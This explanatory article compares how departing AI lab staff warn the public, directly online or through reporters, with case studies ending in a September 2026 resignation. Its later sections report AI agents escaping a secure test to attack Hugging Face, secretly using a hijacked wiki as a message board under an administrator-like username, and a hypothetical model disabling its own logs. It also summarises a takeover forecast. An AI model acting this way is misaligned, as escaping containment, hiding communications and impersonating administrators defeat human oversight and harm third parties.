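# Public warnings by departing AI lab staff: posting directly online compared with going through reporters

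## What routes to the public does a departing AI lab employee have?

Since 2024, people leaving the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence have repeatedly warned the public about their former employers. Some write direct posts, which they publish under their own names on social media or a personal site, with no outside editor deciding what appears. Others talk to journalists, often on condition that their names stay out of the story. The result is a reported story, an article or broadcast in which a journalist gathers, checks and frames what people say. Many warnings use both routes at once.

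The employers here are frontier AI labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The usual examples are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. "Lab" is slightly misleading, since they are large businesses with products, investors and trade secrets.

### What staff can see

AI lab staff often use a model months before the public can, and in a different form. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's private code or start new training runs. Users, academics, reporters and rivals all probe a model once it is on sale, but a model used only inside the company gets none of that scrutiny, and information about it comes out "only when companies choose to disclose". The paper contrasts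 this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a system that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release. Outsiders knew about it because Anthropic chose to mention it in a risk report. Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on internal debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had trouble containing them in internal tests.

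New rules have closed only part of this gap. California now requires large developers to give the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries are confidential and leave out the underlying test data, and that the law provides no independent check on them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers still have no standard procedure for reporting on models they use internally.

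In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former AI lab employees argued that they were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public". Insiders have also been the main source of well-known warnings in older industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, sampled well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that at least 90% worked for the organisation they exposed. But most employees see mainly their own team's part of a company, and people with access to the same facts can interpret them differently. Some of the insiders in Mills' story thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

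### Seven routes, from most control to least

A former employee who wants to reach the public has roughly seven options. The table ranks them by how much control the speaker keeps, though the ranking is approximate in the middle.

| Route | Who decides the wording | Who checks the facts beforehand | Who knows the speaker's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread on social media | The speaker | The speaker alone | Everyone, unless the speaker uses a pseudonym |
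| Own blog | The speaker | The speaker, plus any friend or lawyer they ask | Everyone, unless the speaker uses a pseudonym |
| Podcast interview | The speaker, within the host's questions and cuts | Usually nobody, apart from the host's challenges | Everyone |
| Open letter | The drafters; other signers take it or leave it | The drafters and signers | Everyone, for named signers; normally the organisers, for anonymous ones |
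| Signed newspaper essay | The writer and an opinion editor | The writer, then the editors | Everyone |
| Named interview | The reporter; the speaker supplies quotations | The newsroom | Everyone |
| Anonymous source | The reporter | The newsroom | The reporter and usually an editor |

A thread is a chain of short posts on a platform such as X. Jacob Coxon's September 2026 posts about Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) reported, are one example. A blog has more room for evidence and qualification. An employee needs nobody's permission to publish either, and the platform will not ask for proof, as a newspaper will. Tech Worker Handbook's *Media*, part of a guide for technology employees considering speaking out, attributes this difference to US law, which mostly spares platforms liability for what their users post but holds news publishers responsible for what they assert as fact.

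A departing employee can post under a pseudonym, but doing so can limit news coverage of the warning. The Associated Press, whose reports run in newspapers around the world, forbids its reporters to quote social media posts when they do not know who the poster is.

Podcasts combine features of posting directly and going through reporters. Speakers can explain what they mean at length, in their own voice, but the host chooses the questions and can cut the recording. Few shows check claims the way a newsroom does.

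Open letters are even harder to classify. They count as direct posts because no outside editor reviews them, but an individual signer may have had little or no say in the text. The employer has sometimes helped shape it, so a letter may not be the unprompted view of staff. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed, urged Washington to back an international framework capable of slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

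Letters can also combine named and anonymous signatures. A copy of that petition's signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones on 28 July. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had seven named signers and six anonymous ones, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

A departing employee can write a signed newspaper essay, but the newspaper decides whether to run it, when, and at what length. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* recounts that OpenAI's Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay in February 2026, the same week that Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma posted a two-page letter on X. Very occasionally, a newspaper runs an essay without naming the writer. The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* discusses one in the *Times* by a Trump administration official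 whose identity the editors knew.

An employee who gives an interview, whether named or anonymous, lets the reporter decide what the story is about, which quotations to use and what to set beside them. The Associated Press's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) bars reporters from letting the people they interview approve the text before publication.

People seldom use only one route. The June 2024 letter appeared on the same day as a *New York Times* story that quoted one of its organisers by name. An embargoed exclusive, in which one outlet gets the story early and agrees not to publish before a set hour, makes it easier for the speaker to post at the same moment. In the cases that Beri and Baker collected, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside it.

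The share who choose anonymity is harder to estimate. Only 13% did in Beri and Baker's sample, but they warn that famous cases probably under-represent people who stayed anonymous. *Anonymous Sources*, a case list from AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders, has sixteen anonymous AI safety cases between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's companion list has six named cases over nearly a decade. AIWI picked both sets by hand, and a few of the sixteen rely more on government officials than on lab staff, so the ratio is weak evidence, though it is believable that anonymous cases outnumber named ones.

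### What a source and a reporter agree

Reporters and sources settle in advance what the reporter may do with a conversation, and they have a small vocabulary for it. The Associated Press definitions are a reasonable starting point:

- **On the record:** the reporter may publish the information and quote the source by name. Conversations with a reporter start here unless both sides agree otherwise.
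- **On background:** the reporter may publish the information on conditions the two negotiate, usually a description such as "a former employee" in place of a name.
- **Deep background:** the reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to anyone, even an unnamed source.
- **Off the record:** the reporter may not publish the information.

Not everyone uses these definitions. In Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with the Press*, "deep background" means that the reporter cannot publish the information and can use it only to understand the subject. The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials Whistleblowers Glossary* (2021), from a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, gives the same definition. A former employee who learned the term from either guide and used it with an Associated Press reporter could see information published that they had meant to keep private. "Off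 the record" is no safer, because many sources use the phrase when they mean deep background, according to a technology reporter writing for Santa Clara University.

The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* advises reporters to avoid jargon and state the terms in ordinary words, for example that they will not publish the source's name but may describe the source as someone who worked in a particular office. They have to agree on these terms before the source speaks, because most journalists hold that a source cannot take something off the record after saying it, as EBSCO explains in its overview. Most also hold that a reporter who has made a promise to one source may still look for someone else who will say the same thing openly.

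An anonymous source's name is kept from readers, but not necessarily from the reporter's editors. An Associated Press manager must know who the source is before the material can run, and the *New York Times* adopted a similar rule for its editors in 2016, according to Poynter (2016). The Ethics and Journalism Initiative notes that a promise of anonymity can be a binding contract. Outlets differ in how far they will go to keep that promise, and Tech Worker Handbook tells sources to ask beforehand whether the outlet would fight a subpoena (a legal demand to hand over evidence) for their name.

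### How a newsroom checks a story

Editorial verification is the set of checks a newsroom makes before publishing. Practice varies, but for a serious accusation from an insider, the checks are roughly as follows.

The reporter first establishes who the source is and how they could know what they claim to know. The reporter then examines documents such as emails, memos, screenshots and contracts. If a story depends on them, an Associated Press reporter must tell readers, as far as possible, how they were obtained. Next the reporter looks for other people who can confirm or complicate the account. The Associated Press routinely requires more than one source for anonymous sourcing, except when an authoritative figure provides information so detailed that its accuracy is not in question. A manager reviews the anonymous material, and at many outlets a lawyer reads a contentious draft.

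Near the end of the reporting, the reporter puts the claims to the company and asks for a response. This is a delicate moment for the source, because the employer now knows that a story is coming and may start to wonder who talked. Tech Worker Handbook advises sources to find out when the reporter will send the questions. Mills' article included statements from both OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the employees' fears. When someone posts directly, the company gets no such warning, and its response appears later and elsewhere, if at all.

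If the outlet publishes an error, it owes readers a correction, and the Associated Press insists on labelling it as one. These standards are all published, but readers mostly cannot tell how well a particular reporter follows them on a particular story.

### Judgements, allegations and disclosures

Former staff give three kinds of warning, and much of the argument over which route to use depends on the kind. An invented lab called Corvane can serve as an example.

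A **judgement** is an opinion about how the company behaves, such as "Corvane's leaders treat safety as a box to tick." No document could settle whether that is true, so its weight depends on who is speaking and what they were in a position to see.

A **factual allegation** is a claim that someone could in principle check. For example, a departing employee might say, "Corvane promised outside testers thirty days with every new model before release. They got four days with the last one." A reporter can look up the promise and call the testers.

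A **disclosure of confidential material** makes public something the company has kept private. For example, a departing engineer might post an internal memo recording that an unreleased Corvane model twice switched off its own activity logs.

The categories overlap. If only Corvane's staff knew about the four days, the allegation is also a disclosure. This happens often because the details that make a claim checkable tend to be the ones a company has not published, which is one explanation for why some warnings are vague. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the June 2024 letter for giving few specifics, but acknowledged that the signers' agreements with their employers might be the reason.

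The kind of warning also affects which routes are open. Associated Press rules require anonymous material to be "information and not opinion or speculation", so a bare judgement from an unnamed person should not be published. An employee can post the same judgement on X in a minute. Other outlets are less strict. Mills reported that multiple employees felt executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. This is an anonymous judgement, although one could fairly reply that it is a newsworthy fact that several employees hold it.

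### What departing staff have signed

Two contract terms bear on all of this, along with one form of pay.

A confidentiality agreement forbids a person to reveal a company's non-public information. It covers the Corvane memo and probably the four days too, but it does not normally cover an opinion that reveals no such information. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objects that broad confidentiality agreements at AI companies block its signers from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

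A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing confidential. Saying "Corvane's leaders treat safety as a box to tick" would breach such a clause, and so would the complaint about the testers, even if every figure in it were public.

Vested equity is company shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in equity that vests in stages, for instance a quarter of the grant for each of four years worked. Staff at a private company may have few chances to sell, so a person can leave with most of their wealth still tied up in the firm they want to criticise. If the company can cancel those units or block their sale, it has leverage over former staff long after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put about $2 million of vested equity at risk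 by declining to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*.

These terms apply whichever route the employee takes. An anonymous source who gives a reporter a confidential memo breaks the same agreement as an engineer who posts it under their own name, but the company is less likely to find out who the anonymous source is.

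## What have former staff published themselves, and in what formats?

Former AI lab staff have mostly published opinions themselves about how their employers behave, with little that an outsider could check. The best-known examples since 2024 include threads, a resignation letter, a newspaper essay, forum comments, podcasts and open letters. When more verifiable details came out, a reporter was often involved as well.

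### Threads

Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched how to keep AI systems under control once they became smarter than people. On 17 May 2024 he explained in a thread on X why he had left. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the thread the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

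Most of Leike's thread is his own judgement. He listed subjects that he thought deserved more of OpenAI's effort, such as security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society. He did not name any product he thought the company had released too early, or any manager who had overruled him.

Leike was more concrete about resources. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, the processing power that AI research runs on, which made the research harder. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power in July 2023, but Leike did not mention the promise or say how much the team received. Four days later, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Sam Altman did not contest Leike's thread, and replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.

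Posts in a thread also easily get separated, because people share them one at a time. The post about shiny products drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and Goldman and Kahn took their headline from it. The complaint about compute, which someone with access to OpenAI's records could have confirmed or refuted, was in a different post.

Steven Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024, after four years of safety work, but did not post about it until 27 January 2025, in posts that Nolan (2025) covered for Fortune. Adler called the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that is generally at least as capable as people) "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and wondered whether humanity would survive until he retired.

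Adler criticized the industry more than OpenAI. He argued that a lab that sincerely wanted to be careful would still have to speed up, because its rivals could cut corners to catch up. An economist who had never worked in a lab could have made this argument about incentives. Adler's years at OpenAI gave readers a reason to take it seriously, but he didn't use anything he had learned there as evidence. For instance, he mentioned that he had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities but didn't describe any results.

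### A letter and an essay from the same week

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team, which studied how to reduce the risks from the company's AI systems. He announced his resignation in a letter to colleagues that gave 9 February 2026 as his last day, then posted the letter on X. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprinted the whole letter, which is much gentler than the coverage suggested.

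News stories picked up the sentence "The world is in peril" from Sharma's letter. In the next sentence, he attributed the danger to "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He thanked Anthropic's staff for their kindness, brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions. His only criticism of the company was that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and he said he had seen the same failing in himself and in society at large. He planned to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry. The letter ends with a poem by William Stafford.

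Sharma left out almost everything a reader would need to assess his criticism. He did not say which values had given way, what pressure they had given way to, or which decisions he thought were wrong. He was writing a farewell to colleagues, who presumably knew what he meant, so it may be unfair to expect these details. But once the letter was on X, strangers were reading it as a warning.

Sharma had been far more specific a week earlier, while still at Anthropic, in a study he co-wrote that his letter mentions in half a sentence. According to Hawley, the study covered 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude. The researchers found cases in which the chatbot had endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or had written personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Other researchers can examine and dispute these findings about a product that Anthropic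 sells.

Zoë Hitzig's essay in the *New York Times* is a borderline case of self-publishing, since the newspaper's editors had to approve it. Hitzig, an economist who had spent about two years at OpenAI, resigned on 9 February, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The essay came out two days later.

Hitzig worried that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs when they believed it had no ulterior motive. She did not object to advertising itself, since AI is expensive to run and has to be paid for. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's announced rules and later ones to drift away from them, and she compared this with Facebook's abandoned promises about privacy. She also proposed alternatives, such as independent oversight of how the company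 used people's data.

The essay is still a judgement, and it disclosed nothing about OpenAI's internal deliberations. But it concerns a specific, dated decision and contains a prediction that could prove wrong. Readers could examine the advertisements and the published rules themselves, while Adler's posts and Sharma's letter gave them nothing similar to examine. An editor may have pushed for that precision, or a product that is already public may be easier to write about precisely.

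### Daniel Kokotajlo's forum comments and forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance (policy and planning for advanced AI) and resigned in April 2024. His first public explanation was one line on his profile page at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He said more when other users asked him questions.

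Kokotajlo said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. He was "still not completely free to speak" because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, but he had taken on no further obligations when he left. He was not yet sure what he wanted to say, and he admitted to being "a bit scared of media attention".

Kokotajlo wrote in his comments that it was unclear how to value the equity and that it probably came to "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". The dollar figures usually given in later accounts came from journalists, not from his comments. The *New York Times* put the sum at roughly $1.7 million in June 2024, and TIME wrote "approximately $2 million".

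It is also doubtful that Kokotajlo lost the money. Vox's reporting on the exit agreements led OpenAI to say in May 2024 that it would not take vested equity from people who had refused to sign. Kokotajlo has referred to "the equity I gave up", and the blurb for a 2026 podcast describes him as walking away from $2 million. He did put the money at risk, and when he made the decision he had good reason to think it was gone.

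On 4 June 2024, he said in a statement on X that OpenAI had asked him to sign paperwork containing a non-disparagement clause. He said he understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused. Other former staff could compare this account with their own paperwork, which they could not do with a complaint about a company's culture.

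He also gave figures to the press, telling Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" and did not describe an organised walkout.

Since then Kokotajlo has mainly published forecasts. *AI 2027*, which he and several colleagues released in April 2025, is a story of roughly 50 pages about how AI might develop. In it, AI companies automate their own research in 2027, progress accelerates sharply, and AI systems take over by 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the authors' best guess at what would come next and they had not chosen events to make the story interesting. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast.

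A forecast suits someone who is still under a confidentiality agreement, because it can rest on public evidence and general reasoning, but it is also easy to garble. In *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks*, Bartlett (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for two hours on *The Diary Of A CEO*. The episode's title refers to a 70% chance of AI going "horribly wrong", while its description refers to a 70% chance of human extinction. AI could go horribly wrong without causing human extinction, so a listener would need to hear the interview to know which claim Kokotajlo was making.

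### Podcasts

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from its superalignment team in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. On 4 June he published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with him. Platformer found the paper more complete than the open letter published that day.

About two and a half hours in, Patel asked what had happened. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its most valuable secrets well enough against foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board. The personnel department gave him an official warning for this and told him his concern about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. When OpenAI later fired him, someone at the company told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned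 again.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked information by showing a planning document to outside researchers. He disputed this, saying that he had removed the confidential parts first, and that the line OpenAI objected to, about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, matched what the team had already said in public. He was about to receive equity worth close to $1 million when he lost his job. OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit documents, and he refused.

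Aschenbrenner could have summarized his dismissal in a thread, but it would have been hard to include the order of events, the company's side of the dispute and his concession that he could have been more diplomatic. In an interview, Patel could also stop him and ask for an explanation, but listeners heard only Aschenbrenner's account.

In July 2024 the *New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, a breach Aschenbrenner had alluded to on the podcast. OpenAI told the paper that his security concerns had not led to his departure. The incident was real, then, but he and the company still disagree about why he was fired.

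William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, became more forthcoming over time. He resigned in February 2024, and in May he posted a short note on LessWrong that described his work but not why he had left. When someone asked, he answered, "no comment". By early July he was discussing his reasons at length on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast*. In between, OpenAI had said it did not intend to enforce its non-disparagement agreements with former staff, which may explain the change.

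Saunders told Kantrowitz that he had spent three years asking himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo space programme or the *Titanic*, and had come to think it was closer to the *Titanic* because it put new products first. Apollo's engineers took large risks but studied them carefully and built in backups, while the *Titanic*'s owners trusted a ship that people called unsinkable and did not carry enough lifeboats. An hour of conversation let Saunders explain what he meant, but the comparison is still a judgement. He made a more specific accusation in September 2024, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models.

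### Open letters

The thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI companies to change how they treated critics. They asked each company to commit to four things:

1. It would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It would set up a way for current and former staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
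3. It would let staff raise concerns about risks in public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signers qualified the fourth request by accepting that staff should first use a company's anonymous process, once an adequate one existed, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, still objected publicly that the request would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. He thought that lab leaders had tolerated, and even supported, staff worrying openly about AI because staff kept the companies' secrets, and that if they stopped, product teams would no longer invite safety researchers to sensitive meetings. His objection is serious, but the tolerance he described was less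 secure than he implied, since four OpenAI employees had just decided that they could not safely sign a letter about free speech with their own names.

The letter does not describe any dangerous model or skipped test. One signer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at his present or former employer. He signed because he thought staff at every lab should have the right to speak if they ever needed it.

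Examples appeared only in that day's *New York Times*. Kokotajlo told the paper that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, and that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety". He said Altman had seemed to agree, but little had changed. Platformer's Casey Newton could find only one specific complaint in the article, that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. This was the day's most checkable claim, and it largely held up. Microsoft denied it at first but later acknowledged to the *Times* that a small trial in India had used an early version of the model.

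The signers of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" were current rather than departing staff. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July, all working at companies that build frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) gave it as 1,324 a few days later.

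The signers wanted the means to slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that companies were under intense pressure to compete just as AI was beginning to speed up its own development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, so it was not a staff revolt. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared first-day signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces his tally, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab. The percentages are rough, but clearly only a minority signed, even at Anthropic, where the chief executive had. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, even though their own executives supported the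 letter. That suggests some staff expect trouble from even mild public statements, though a few may just have wanted to avoid attention.

### How many of these warnings are judgements?

Several of these cases mix judgements, allegations and disclosures. The table classes each by its main content.

| Case | Format | Main class | Most checkable claim about an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Thread | Judgement | His team sometimes lacked computing power |
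| Adler, January 2025 | Thread | Judgement | None |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Letter | Judgement | None |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Newspaper essay | Judgement | OpenAI was testing advertisements, which was already public |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2024 | Forum comments and a statement on X | Allegation | Refusing to sign the exit agreement would cost him his vested equity |
| Kokotajlo, since 2025 | Forecasts | Judgement | None |
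| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Podcast | Allegation, with some disclosure | OpenAI told him that his security memo contributed to his firing |
| Saunders, July 2024 | Podcast | Judgement | None central to his argument |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Open letter | Allegation | Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Open letter | Judgement | None |

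By this count, seven of the ten are judgements. That number is tentative because these are famous cases rather than a representative sample, and because the two open letters are mostly requests, which fit none of the classes well. A stricter reader might count *A Right to Warn* as a judgement, but it seems hard to justify reclassifying enough cases the other way to change the majority.

Confidentiality agreements probably account for much of this. Kokotajlo said that his still bound him, and Leike complained about compute without giving the figures that would have been confidential. But some of these people may have had no secrets to tell. Adler's argument about racing did not depend on confidential information, and Nanda said that he had nothing to report.

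All three allegations include complaints about how OpenAI or its competitors treated staff who might speak up. Former employees could describe that treatment from experience without revealing how a model worked, but none of the ten published a company's internal documents. The public saw OpenAI's exit paperwork because Vox obtained and published it.

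## What happened when Jacob Coxon posted his resignation in September 2026?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on Tuesday 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. His warning, like those of the people who had left before him, was mostly a judgement. But colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of it within hours, and the company's chief executive did so within the week. By the end of the month, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. It is unclear how many of these events Coxon caused.

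### The months before

Coxon posted his resignation at a bad time for the AI companies. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*). In one case, several OpenAI models worked together to escape a secure test and attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff did not notice at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

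Another incident came out days before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks together. Some of their edits appeared under a username nearly identical to the administrator's. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months before disclosing it.

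Senior people in the industry were already asking for restraint, and some had signed the July letter on pacing AI development. On Sunday 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

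The companies kept developing AI despite Coxon's warning. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. The US government was not pressing the companies to stop. Trump had told reporters the previous Friday that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that the contest was between the United States and China.

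### What the seven posts claimed

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quoted most of Coxon's thread, and a technology blogger, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, numbered several of the posts. In order, Coxon made these claims:

1. He had resigned after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.) Neither company was acting responsibly, and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".
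2. Nobody should underestimate the technology. AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power, and progress was not slowing.
3. AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This was no marketing stunt, since executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press than they used in private.
4. The two companies had different failings. Many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they thought nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.
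5. No private company should take this gamble alone. Trying to solve alignment at top speed would require "extraordinary confidence" that no better course existed.
6. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for US labs to agree on a slower pace. But the world was not on track to prevent a global race, and preventing one might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".
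7. Researchers at the labs should ask themselves whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence whose mind they did not rigorously understand. They could carry on because "it's happening anyway", or they could call for different conditions.

Most of this is opinion about companies and prediction about technology, but the claim about what developers believe and what senior people say in private is a factual allegation. A reporter could not easily check it because private conversations leave few records, but colleagues could confirm or deny it.

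According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He published no documents, and he later acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believed.

### The Wall Street Journal's exclusive

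Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted on X, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes. The best evidence for this order is an earlier Gizmodo article, *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All*, which says that the *Journal* reported his departure on Tuesday evening, "a little before" he began posting. Sceptics whom paddo cites put the gap at 18 minutes, a second-hand figure but one consistent with Gizmodo's account. Nolan dated the thread to Monday, which looks like a mistake, since the Associated Press and Axios both give Tuesday.

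The *Journal*'s story, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, included details missing from the thread. Coxon told the *Journal* that many colleagues used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach to self-improving models. He also said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". That is a shorter timetable than the one in the thread, which was about dying from AI rather than losing control of it.

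Coxon then gave more interviews, to Axios on Wednesday and to WIRED and TIME. He told WIRED that he might write independent commentary, or work for an auditor or another outside body that monitors AI companies. He did not answer messages from the Associated Press.

Some critics saw a coordinated campaign. They pointed out that three AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes, and made claims about who funds fellowships in AI safety advocacy. paddo thought the funding claims were poorly supported, though nobody had answered them, and that an ordinary press embargo explained the rest.

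Coxon and the *Journal* clearly coordinated, as any embargoed exclusive requires. The quick reposts are weak evidence of any coordination beyond that, because people who work on AI policy watch X closely and, if the sceptics' figure is right, the *Journal*'s story had already been online for 18 minutes when the thread began.

To show that this was a campaign in the stronger sense, critics would need evidence that an organisation planned or paid for the resignation. Ordinary press practice seems the much more likely explanation. Even if advocates helped Coxon, we would learn more about his motives than about whether AI developers fear what they are building.

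The exclusive means this case is only partly an example of posting directly. A reporter had questioned Coxon before anyone read the thread, though it was the thread that passed 100 million views within days.

### How colleagues and companies replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

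Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that Coxon's thread was "very worth reading". He said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. Coxon had written something similar about Anthropic in his fourth post.

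Marks was also more informative than Coxon about the technical problem. He wrote that researchers have methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but nothing that aligns them robustly. The plan, to the extent that there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He said that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that this was the intent of the July letter. The letter asked only for the means to slow down, so Marks's account of what its signers wanted goes further than the text.

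A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). According to paddo, two OpenAI safety staff posted, in a personal capacity, that they also thought the labs should slow down.

In these replies, Coxon's colleagues stated for themselves the beliefs he had attributed to them. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Former lab staff had made such claims before, but this time the head of alignment science agreed publicly while still employed.

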